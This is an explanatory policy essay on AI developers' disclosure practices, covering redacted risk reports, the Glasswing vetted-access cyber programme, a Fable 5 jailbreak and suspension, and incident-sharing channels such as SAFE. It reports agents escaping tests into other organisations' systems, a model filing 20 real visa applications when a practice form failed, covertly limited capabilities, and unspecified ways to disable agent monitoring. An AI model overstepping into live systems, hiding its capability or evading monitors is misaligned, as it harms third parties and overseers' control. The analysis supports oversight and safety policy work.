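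Anthropic searched the old conversations and found no clear misuse. It published a detailed account of the failure, including that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its contractors. The account was a good candidate for publication because the filters had covered that traffic since April, so it gave attackers little they could use, while other developers could check for the same mistake. Anthropic said it published the account partly to prompt those checks.

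Anthropic chose instead to remove another incident entirely. It had asked its model Claude Mythos 5 to check the draft for omissions and excessive redactions, with access to internal documents, Slack channels and code. The output of this 24-minute review ranked the missing incident among the most informative about alignment, suggested that a less specific version could have been published, and concluded that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Anthropic published this criticism and called it fair, but did not restore the incident.

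A model's opinion of its own maker's safety report is weak evidence, and the output began with a note about the conflict of interest. But the model had wider access than METR had in 2025, and Anthropic had little to gain by publishing a complaint about its own secrecy. An outside reviewer who saw the incident could have determined whether a summary was possible. The trust had the power to request a review but had not done so. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought it should at least request one next time.

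### Hiding weaknesses from the models themselves

The August report also withholds some details for an unusual reason. Anthropic monitors its AI agents for dangerous behaviour, but the monitoring doesn't cover all their work, and there are simple ways to disable it. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic described these weaknesses only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search indexes and training data.

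Passages may be removed to keep AI systems from reading them. If they were public, a future model might learn from its training data how to avoid being monitored, and an agent with web access might look this up. Removing them is meant to prevent accidents as well as misuse.

The reason is specific enough about who could use the information, and how, to be taken seriously, and it should no longer apply once Anthropic has fixed the weaknesses. Readers also learn that the weaknesses exist, so they can put less trust in Anthropic's claims about monitoring. But they can't judge how easily a model might disable the monitoring, which is a large part of the case that the agents are safe.

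Developers have milder options than removing passages. METR, for example, ended its 2025 review with a "canary", a unique string of characters that lets developers find a document and exclude it from training data. A canary would keep the text available to human critics, but it works only if every developer filters for it. It also doesn't stop an agent from finding the text through a web search, or a person from using the text to help an agent escape. Private review is therefore safer for passages that describe how to switch off monitoring.

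### What to disclose about models used inside the company

The monitoring matters most for models that developers use for their own research, because these models may have access to training systems and model weights. Some are never released to the public, so outsiders cannot test them even with the legal protections that Longpre and colleagues wanted.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose that developers disclose the capabilities, use, safety measures and governance of the models they deploy internally. Developers would report, for example, how long the models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, whether anyone has tested if a model can fool its monitors, and which uses the company forbids. The proposal covers any model that does sensitive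 internal work, even if it is also on sale.

Each disclosure has risks. Figures on computing power could reveal a company's plans, and news that one company is shifting its computers towards automated research might push its rivals to do the same. Details of safeguards could help adversaries or misaligned models evade them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these problems by publishing summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. Some information, such as how an internal model relates to public ones, could go to auditors first and be made public after a short delay.

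Their best evidence for outside access comes from tests of safeguards. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Government testers in Britain and the US found ways past filters that Anthropic and OpenAI had shared with them privately, and the companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards. The companies did not have to publish the weaknesses for any of this work.

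Summaries can also hide information that is merely embarrassing. Suppose human experts review 30% of the changes to a company's training process. The company could write that "experts review important changes", which sounds better and reveals nothing to competitors. The 30% figure would hardly help an attacker, but it would worry regulators and customers. Charnock and colleagues accept that their approach can't remove this reputational risk, and argue that companies benefit from finding bad practices before they cause an incident. That is true in the long run, but the managers who choose the wording may care more about the next few months.

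Laws leave much of this choice to companies. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to submit quarterly summaries. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires reports on how a model has been used, including in developing other models. Charnock and colleagues found that neither specifies what developers should disclose or make public about their internal models. A regulator could therefore receive a precise figure from one company and only a general reassurance from another.

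### Sharing the details of risk models

The same question arises when developers or governments try to calculate risks. A risk model estimates how likely a series of events is to end in harm. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts to list what such models still lack. They argue that progress will depend partly on independent evaluation and on "transparent and tiered disclosure", meaning that different readers see different amounts of detail. They also note that laws and codes require assessments of systemic risk but don't settle how to do them.

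An invented example shows why a risk model might need tiers. An attack has three steps, and each can succeed only if the previous one does. Without AI, the steps have success rates of 50%, 10% and 80%, so the whole attack succeeds 4% of the time. A new AI model raises the second step's rate to 30%, which raises the attack's rate to 12%.

The developer can safely publish that the risk has tripled. Defenders could learn from the separate figures which step to guard, but attackers could also learn where to use the model. Outsiders can't check the total without these figures, and one badly chosen figure can change it a lot. If the second step's chance is really 60%, the total is 24%. A trusted body could check the separate figures and publish the range of totals it considers plausible, which would help readers more than a statement that the calculation looks reasonable.

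### How much a reviewer's approval is worth

As an illustration, suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a report's cuts hide something that would change its conclusion. A good reviewer would object in 80% of such cases, and needlessly in 5% of the others. If she raises no objection, the reader's estimate should fall to about 2%. If she fears losing future work and so objects in only 40% of the cases that deserve it, the estimate should fall only to about 7%, which is why it matters who picks and pays her.

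Anthropic picks the reviewers under its own policy, subject to the trust's approval. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the review cannot have family or romantic ties to its staff. The policy also warns against teams whose success depends "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, so a team that earns 90% of its income from them could still be chosen. The policy has no rule on who pays for the review, and METR did not state in its 2025 review whether anyone had paid for it. Every review should include this information. Reviewers would have less reason to please Anthropic's management if the trust chose them and paid them from a fixed budget.

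Reviewers can publish disagreement, as METR did, but readers can't easily judge a disagreement that rests on secret information. If METR had thought the compute estimate showed that Opus 4 was dangerous, it could have told readers that it disagreed because of the estimate, but not what the estimate was. Readers would have had to choose between trusting METR and trusting Anthropic. Anthropic could make this less likely by letting reviewers publish rough ranges for the most important figures.

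METR's own reports give companies more control in some ways. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several companies supplied private information, and METR wrote the assessment. Any company could leave the project silently before approving the use of its information, so readers would not have known if the company with the worst results had left. Companies could also remove details about themselves, and METR noted these removals only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the project to provide robust accountability, though it considered the terms better than earlier ones that required companies' approval for certain reports.

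GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Risk Reports increase transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting. An occasional review of one section does little to reduce that reliance.

Readers also have trouble telling a safety redaction from a commercial one. In 2025 Anthropic gave both reasons in a single sentence that covered all its cuts. By April 2026, in its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had dropped the word "directly" from the safety reason, so it could remove text that would increase the risk of misuse at all. The change may be only stylistic, but it makes the reason broader. The July rule that Anthropic should try to justify each cut is an improvement, though Anthropic warns that many justifications will be very general.

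Anthropic could label each cut with one of its policy's four reasons, and the reviewer could confirm the labels. A label such as "public safety" on a paragraph about monitoring would reveal almost nothing to an attacker. If most of the labels were "intellectual property", readers would know that the company had made most of the cuts to protect its business.

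## Vetted access to models with dangerous cyber skills

A developer can also withhold a whole model from the public and give access only to users it has vetted. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 because of what people might do with it, whereas Anthropic had evidence of what its model could do. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and some in every major operating system and web browser.

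In June 2026, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that many other developers would have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Restricting access to Mythos Preview could therefore give defenders a head start on attackers but not lasting protection.

### Who got access and what they had to share

Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, began with eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

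Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Journalists identified a few anyway. Tech Brew listed the Pentagon, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had access. There is a reasonable security argument for hiding the names, since publishing them would show anyone who wants to steal access whom to attack. But Anthropic could have published the number of members in each country and industry to help outsiders judge whether it was choosing the most important defenders or the best-connected ones.

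Members did not have to share much. Anthropic wrote at the launch that members would exchange information and best practices "to the extent they're able". Their agreements included confidentiality terms. An Anthropic spokesperson said the partners had requested these terms, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. Anthropic loosened them in May. Quartz (2026) reports that members could now share findings, tools and code with regulators, industry bodies and the public, at their own discretion. A bank that finds a flaw in a payment system could therefore warn other banks that use it, but Anthropic's published terms don't require it to.

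Outside experts disagreed about the arrangement. The software developer Willison (2026) supported the restriction on the day of the launch, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it.

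Some evidence counts against Schneier's claim about the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reported that Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser with Mythos Preview's help, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. But Anthropic chose which results to present, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. Schneier's complaint about the missing details is easier to answer now than it was in May.

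### Reporting flaws without revealing them

Anthropic also used its models to search for security flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain much of it. Six outside security firms try to reproduce the suspected flaws, and Anthropic or the firms then report the real ones privately to the maintainers.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) sets the usual deadline for disclosing a vulnerability publicly at 90 days, or sooner if a patch comes out. Anthropic generally waits another 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, so people have time to install it. It may give maintainers 14 extra days if they are making progress. If attackers are exploiting a critical flaw, it aims for a fix within seven days. When a maintainer doesn't reply within 30 days, Anthropic tries to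 pass the report to an outside coordinator.

Anthropic keeps the details of each finding secret until the deadline, but publishes a hash of it in the meantime. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. Anyone with the document can repeat the calculation, but recovering the document from the hash is practically impossible, and changing a single letter produces a different hash. When Anthropic publishes a finding, readers can check that it hasn't altered the text since it posted the hash.

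This method combines secrecy with later checking better than a redacted page does, but readers can't learn anything about a flaw from its hash alone, or even confirm that the hashed text describes one. Once Anthropic has reported a flaw to the maintainer, it also publishes the flaw's status, severity ratings and discovery date, but it names the software and the type of flaw only after the deadline. The dates beside the hashes come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared, so they don't prove when Anthropic found a flaw.

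### How many flaws maintainers fixed

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of its open-source findings. On 2 November it stood as follows:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Some of the unpatched reports are probably false alarms, since Anthropic had sent 3,225 reports without a check by an outside firm. Anthropic may also miss some patches in its count. But the main reason for the low rate seems to be a shortage of people to do the repairs. In May, several maintainers told Anthropic they were overwhelmed, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

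The number of patches rose from 421 in late August to 629 on 2 November, about 92 a month. At that rate, maintainers would need about four years to get through the other 4,458 reports, far longer than the 6 to 12 months Anthropic expected other developers to take to catch up.

Companies can often repair their own code much faster than open-source projects can. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Wider access to Mythos would therefore not help open-source software much unless more people were available to review and install the fixes. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. The fund pays in credits for using Claude, which can help volunteers write patches but don't provide them with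 an income.

These counts exclude what the Glasswing partners found in their own systems. By 22 May Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical, but Anthropic gave no total for how many the partners had fixed.

The public ledger of hashes allowed some outside checking. Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found only 202 fixed flaws in it when Anthropic's headline figure was 421. Among the flaws whose severity both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data about security flaws, but anyone can repeat his count. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals, explaining in *About this dashboard* (2026) that many reported findings were duplicates.

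Garrity also found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. Other people were evidently finding some of the same flaws, so *p* in the earlier formula was well above zero for at least part of Anthropic's list. An attacker might find them too, which makes a long queue of unreported flaws more dangerous.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards that included classifiers to block dangerous requests. Both used the same underlying model, so only those safeguards kept the public from Mythos-level hacking skills.

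Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality right away, so it cut off everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had described a jailbreak only verbally, and Anthropic had to infer which report had prompted the order.

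The report came from researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business was a Glasswing partner. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon engineers gave the report to the Commerce Department on 12 June, according to the Miami Herald (2026), and the order came the same day.

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow, meaning that it unlocked one kind of behaviour and not hacking in general. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws. Every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration code. If this is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

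The government may still have had a good reason to act. A bypass found within three days of release could be a sign that worse ones will follow, and officials could not know how narrow it was until someone tested it. Anthropic argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so applying the same standard to all of them would essentially stop all new releases. The two sides had no agreed rule for how serious a jailbreak must be before a government should intervene.

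Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 resumed the next day. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He did not say whether officials had come to agree that the jailbreak was narrow. Fortune (2026) reported that he also spoke of ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests, but it is unclear what he meant by this.

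The public could check very little of this. Anthropic named the models it tested but did not publish the prompts or code, so outsiders couldn't repeat the comparison. It also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong, but it gave no test results from CAISI.

Anthropic had a good reason to keep the bypass private, but that reason doesn't apply to the software flaws, which Anthropic described as minor and already known. Anthropic or CAISI could have published the code containing the flaws and the results for each model without explaining how anyone got past Fable 5's safeguards. Independent researchers could then have tested Anthropic's main claim.

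Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposes four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily people can find the technique

These are similar to the questions Shevlane and Dafoe asked about publishing research. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two, but the published account doesn't give enough information to score the others. The companies drafting the scale also sell or host the models it would apply to, so a government would need its own testers to confirm the scores.

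### How Anthropic and OpenAI check users

OpenAI also screens people who want fewer restrictions on security work, through a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. By June it was using a two-tier system and vetting both individual researchers and organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). In May it launched Daybreak, a programme similar to Glasswing that helps developers build AI-based protection into their software. OpenAI promised to combine Daybreak with "trust, verification, proportional safeguards, and accountability", but this phrase doesn't specify the conditions.

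Anthropic has published much more detailed rules. In October 2026 it expanded its existing scheme to three levels and began moving Glasswing members into the highest. The December version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes them:

| Level | Who can apply | Main uses | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
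| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems, developing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure | Up to 25 | None |

An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team access, a security firm must also show evidence of its work, such as an industry accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized access.

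Approval relaxes only the safeguards against hacking. At every level of access, Anthropic still forbids extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data. It normally records what members do so that it can look for misuse, but it exempts some organisations. That exemption is a weakness, because a photo ID doesn't show what somebody will do later.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies, which explicitly allow removal for reasons including serving customers through an unapproved product. Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days, but Anthropic doesn't promise to give reasons or let them appeal to anyone outside the company. IBBIS, which controls access to the DNA-screening data, gives rejected applicants reasons that they can dispute.

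The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explained some grounds for refusing access. Anthropic considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are sensible but hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's reported place in Glasswing. A firm in a country whose government Anthropic distrusts may also be unable to prove it is trustworthy.

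Giving people a model's results without access to the model avoids some of these judgements. Since August, business customers have been able to use Mythos 5 to scan their own code and get a list of flaws and suggested repairs. They can't give the model other instructions, such as to write an exploit. This suits a hospital that wants safer software, but not a researcher who wants to study the model.

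### What researchers who study accidents need

A security team needs working results from a model and rarely has to know how the model produced them. A researcher studying accidents often does. To find out whether a model would sabotage its developer's work, for example, she may need more than its final answers:

| Type of access | What she can test |
|---|---|
| The public product | How the model and its safeguards behave together |
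| A version without safeguards | What the underlying model does when no filter intervenes |
| Raw reasoning | Whether a harmful plan appears in the reasoning but not the answer |
| Further training | Whether training can bring out behaviour that ordinary tests miss |
| Internal workings | Whether activity inside the model fits the reasons it writes down |

Verified security workers get something close to the second type, but only for hacking. None of the three levels in Anthropic's programme includes the last three types. Anthropic also supports work on benchmarks through its External Researcher Access Program. Programmes like this typically pay for the use of models already on sale, which helps researchers who can't afford many tests but doesn't let them see anything new. Researchers can study the inner workings of models with downloadable weights without asking permission, but what they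 learn may not apply to Mythos.

In June Anthropic named "safety testers" among the groups it wanted to prioritise in later expansions of Glasswing. By then about 200 organisations had access, so safety testing had evidently not been the programme's main purpose.

Government institutes get more access. Anthropic worked with the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute to test Fable 5's safeguards before release. After the June dispute, it promised designated US government partners early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power. This should help testers find dangerous skills and weak safeguards. But the arrangement is voluntary, and Anthropic did not mention access to the models' raw reasoning or internal workings, which matter more for accidents.

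Researchers also need to know whether the model they are testing has been limited. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it covertly limited the model's usefulness for AI research. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company reversed the policy a day later, after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Suppose a model can complete 60% of a set of research tasks, but a hidden limit reduces this to 40%. A researcher measuring how close AI is to automating research would report 40% and have no reason to doubt it. If the model had openly refused, she would at least have known that data was missing.

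When the cyber classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic now tells users when this happens, so researchers can exclude those answers from their results.

### Leaks, unequal access and dependence

Vetted access to a model is easier to revoke than access to a document. The model stays on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, so Anthropic can close a stolen account. But an intruder might still get a working exploit before anyone notices. If all of the roughly 200 Glasswing organisations used their full allowance at the highest level, 5,000 people would have access, and any of them could misuse it or lose a password.

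The list of unrepaired flaws may be an even more attractive target. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the flaws those firms had reviewed. Some of the others were duplicates or not worth fixing. The rest would be very useful to a thief, who wouldn't need a powerful model to find them. Reporting flaws faster would leave fewer of them secret but add to the load on maintainers who already can't keep up.

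Admitting fewer people reduces the risk of leaks but leaves more defenders without help. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if the total is only 200,000, Glasswing had reached about 0.1% of them by June. Axios reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access, which tends to favour those with money and contacts. A small security company outside the programme may also lose customers to a competitor inside it, however good its staff are.

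The later verification programme is fairer in this respect, because an independent researcher can apply with a passport and a paid account. But independent researchers can get only Defense access, however skilled they are. Those outside the US face a further risk, because the June order targeted foreign nationals, and when the government began to relax it, the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were American.

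People with vetted access depend on decisions they can't influence. Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 in June although they had broken no rules, and a researcher in the middle of a long experiment with Fable 5 would have lost nearly three weeks. Testers may also soften their criticism to keep their access. A safe harbor could protect a critical tester from a lawsuit, but it would not oblige Anthropic to admit her to a restricted programme.

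When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body might eventually be best suited to run this kind of work. Such a body could decide who gets access, hear appeals and publish how many people it turns away. It would need enough authority to admit researchers whom Anthropic would rather refuse. As of December 2026, Anthropic still decided who was admitted, and the US government took part only at the highest level.

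## Confidential channels for threats and safety incidents

Someone who finds a flaw in a program can usually report it to the program's maintainers. It is less obvious whom a developer should tell about a new jailbreak, a customer who seems to be planning an attack, or an AI agent that has gone beyond its instructions. Other developers' models may have the same weakness, a government may need to act, and people outside the company may already have been harmed. A public announcement would reach all of them, but it would also reach attackers. Companies and governments have therefore set up or proposed private channels for sharing this kind of information.

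### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that proposed reporting tiers for biological tests, warned that people often confuse three activities. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates them like this:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
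| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, by a deadline | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Direction | Between all participants | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Audience | Developers, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The company's own teams and those affected |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing the harm and repairing the cause |

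Incident reporting, unlike information sharing, is usually a legal duty, though a company can also report an incident voluntarily.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a 2026 case that involved at least two of these. Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. Stopping the model was incident response, and telling the government was incident reporting. Warning other developers that a model may look for a live website when a test page breaks would be information sharing. The State Department needed to know which applications were false. Another developer would have no use for that detail but could use the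 general warning to check its own tests.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Forum announced on 28 March 2025 that all its member firms had signed an agreement to share safety information. They first tried it out among Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information:

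- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways of corrupting a model's training data
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who is behind them and what methods they use
- capabilities of concern, such as skills that could help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, or that let a model act on its own

The agreement is mostly about misuse. When an agent breaks its limits without being asked to, the incident doesn't fit the agreement's categories well, because it is an event rather than a capability or an outside threat. Yet the Forum argued in its 2026 brief that voluntary sharing is generally the best way to handle minor incidents and near misses. If that is right, its members should add both to the agreement's categories.

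Members may use what they receive only for nine purposes, including detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards and doing safety research. The limit is meant to reassure a company that its rivals won't use its disclosures to build better products, but it would be hard to enforce, because an engineer who has learned how a rival's model fails will still know it when she returns to other work.

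*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 progress update from the Frontier Model Forum, said members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the channel to develop guidance and test data on "dual-use prompts", questions that either a scientist or an attacker might ask. The Forum said the shared information had helped firms make their models safer.

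The update contains no figures and no example of a member fixing a flaw because another member had reported it. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many findings the members exchanged, whether all six contributed, or whether any held back their worst problems.

The last two are a concern because a company can benefit from the channel without sharing anything. Suppose each of the six companies shares ten findings a year. For each finding, the company that shares it loses 1 unit, in staff time and embarrassment, and each of the others gains 0.5 units. A company then gains 25 units from the 50 findings it receives and loses 10 by sharing its own, for a net gain of 15. A company that shares nothing while the others carry on gains the full 25. If every company reasons this way, the channel stays open but they share very little through it.

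The members may know who contributes and pressure those who don't. The Forum could reassure outsiders, without helping attackers, by publishing a yearly table of how many findings each member shared in each category, how many led to a repair, and how long the repairs took.

### Using the channel against model copying

In April 2026 it emerged that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to detect distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies were looking for people who did it without permission, especially in China. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while the Forum and the other two companies declined to comment.

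The companies argue that copying is a safety risk because a copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards, so someone could ask it for help with a deadly pathogen. They also have a clear commercial interest, since copies can undercut the originals on price. An unnamed source said US officials estimated the lost profits at billions of dollars a year.

The safety and commercial concerns can both be real, but they apply to different cases. A model's answers to 100,000 virology questions could make a student model trained on them more dangerous, while answers to 100,000 customer service questions would mainly make it a better rival product. A channel for safety alone would give priority to cases like the virology one, and its members would worry less about a copy that kept its safeguards. The companies seem to object to all unauthorised copying of their models, and the reports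 described the problem as a breach of their terms of service. That looks more like a commercial concern than a safety one, although the same evidence could serve both. The companies had also not shown how much Chinese developers' progress depended on copying.

Sharing information about suspicious accounts may not be enough to stop people from copying a model. Martindale (2026) wrote in September, in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, that direct attacks may be simple to stop, but that copiers can also buy other people's conversations with a model. Those conversations might come from ordinary customers whose accounts look normal.

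### Antitrust and liability

Antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors, since companies that share details of their prices, customers or plans may use them to avoid competing. The text of a jailbreak reveals little about any of these. Sharing a list of customers suspected of copying raises more concern, because several companies might then refuse to serve the same customer. People familiar with the work against distillation said that uncertainty about antitrust rules was limiting what the companies shared. Before the 2025 agreement, the Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers to define what they could exchange and set up legal protections. The government could help by publishing a list of safety information that companies may exchange freely, but it would need to decide whether to include evidence of copying.

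Liability discourages companies from being candid, particularly about accidents. A useful incident report covers what failed, when the company noticed, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same details. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to write as little as possible.

The Forum also recommends that taking part in an information-sharing scheme should not trigger a duty to report to regulators, because such a duty would make companies share less. That is probably true, but the recommendation could also leave six rival companies knowing about a danger that no regulator has heard of. A better compromise might be for a regulator to agree not to use a company's candid analysis against it, while still requiring a short notice that the incident had happened and remaining free to investigate it by other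 means.

The US government may be moving towards some protection for companies that report serious incidents. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, officials advised federal agencies in November 2026 to limit these companies' regulatory liability for 12 months. Emergent is a software company and its account relies on an unnamed official, so this needs confirmation. Even if the account is accurate, advice to agencies would not stop private lawsuits.

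### The SAFE proposal

A much larger group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, has proposed a channel for accidents. The alliance, which had grown to more than 120 organisations a week after its launch, published a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) on 4 August 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the contributors. The proposal came shortly after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems.

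Members would have to report any incident in which an AI system gets into someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects it shouldn't. They would also report some near misses. These rules would apply even if the agent believed it was in a simulation, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Members would keep the agent's instructions, action records and permissions so that others could reconstruct what happened.

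The draft sets these deadlines:

| Deadline | What a member must do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tell the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential initial report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

SAFE would look for failures that recur across its members and recommend ways to prevent them, sometimes with tests or detection rules that anyone could reuse. It therefore promises the public more than the Forum does. But according to Cybersecurity Dive, the 30-day report is subject to "security, legal and investigative constraints", and a company's lawyers could probably cite such a constraint for most incidents.

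Near misses should be the most valuable reports to share. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued this in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, on the grounds that nobody publishes an account of an agent that probed a boundary and failed to cross it. Near misses are also much more common than incidents, which makes it easier to tell whether a safeguard works. Suppose a company's agents try to leave their test environment 100 times in a year, and its outer defences stop 95% of the attempts. The next year, after a change in training, they try only 60 times. Escapes fall from five to three, which could easily be luck. The fall from 100 attempts to 60 is much harder to attribute to chance, at least if the attempts are independent of each other.

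SAFE's biggest weakness is its membership. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined when the draft came out. Amazon and Microsoft belong to both groups, but the Forum's limits on the use of shared information may prevent them from passing on what they learn from it. SAFE also offers no legal protection to companies that report. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share, but no one had yet had to send in a damaging report. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments.

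### Where the aviation comparison fails

SAFE uses NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as its model. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics use that system to report mistakes and close calls in confidence. NASA removes the names before it analyses the reports. A separate agency regulates aviation, and it generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations they report promptly. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

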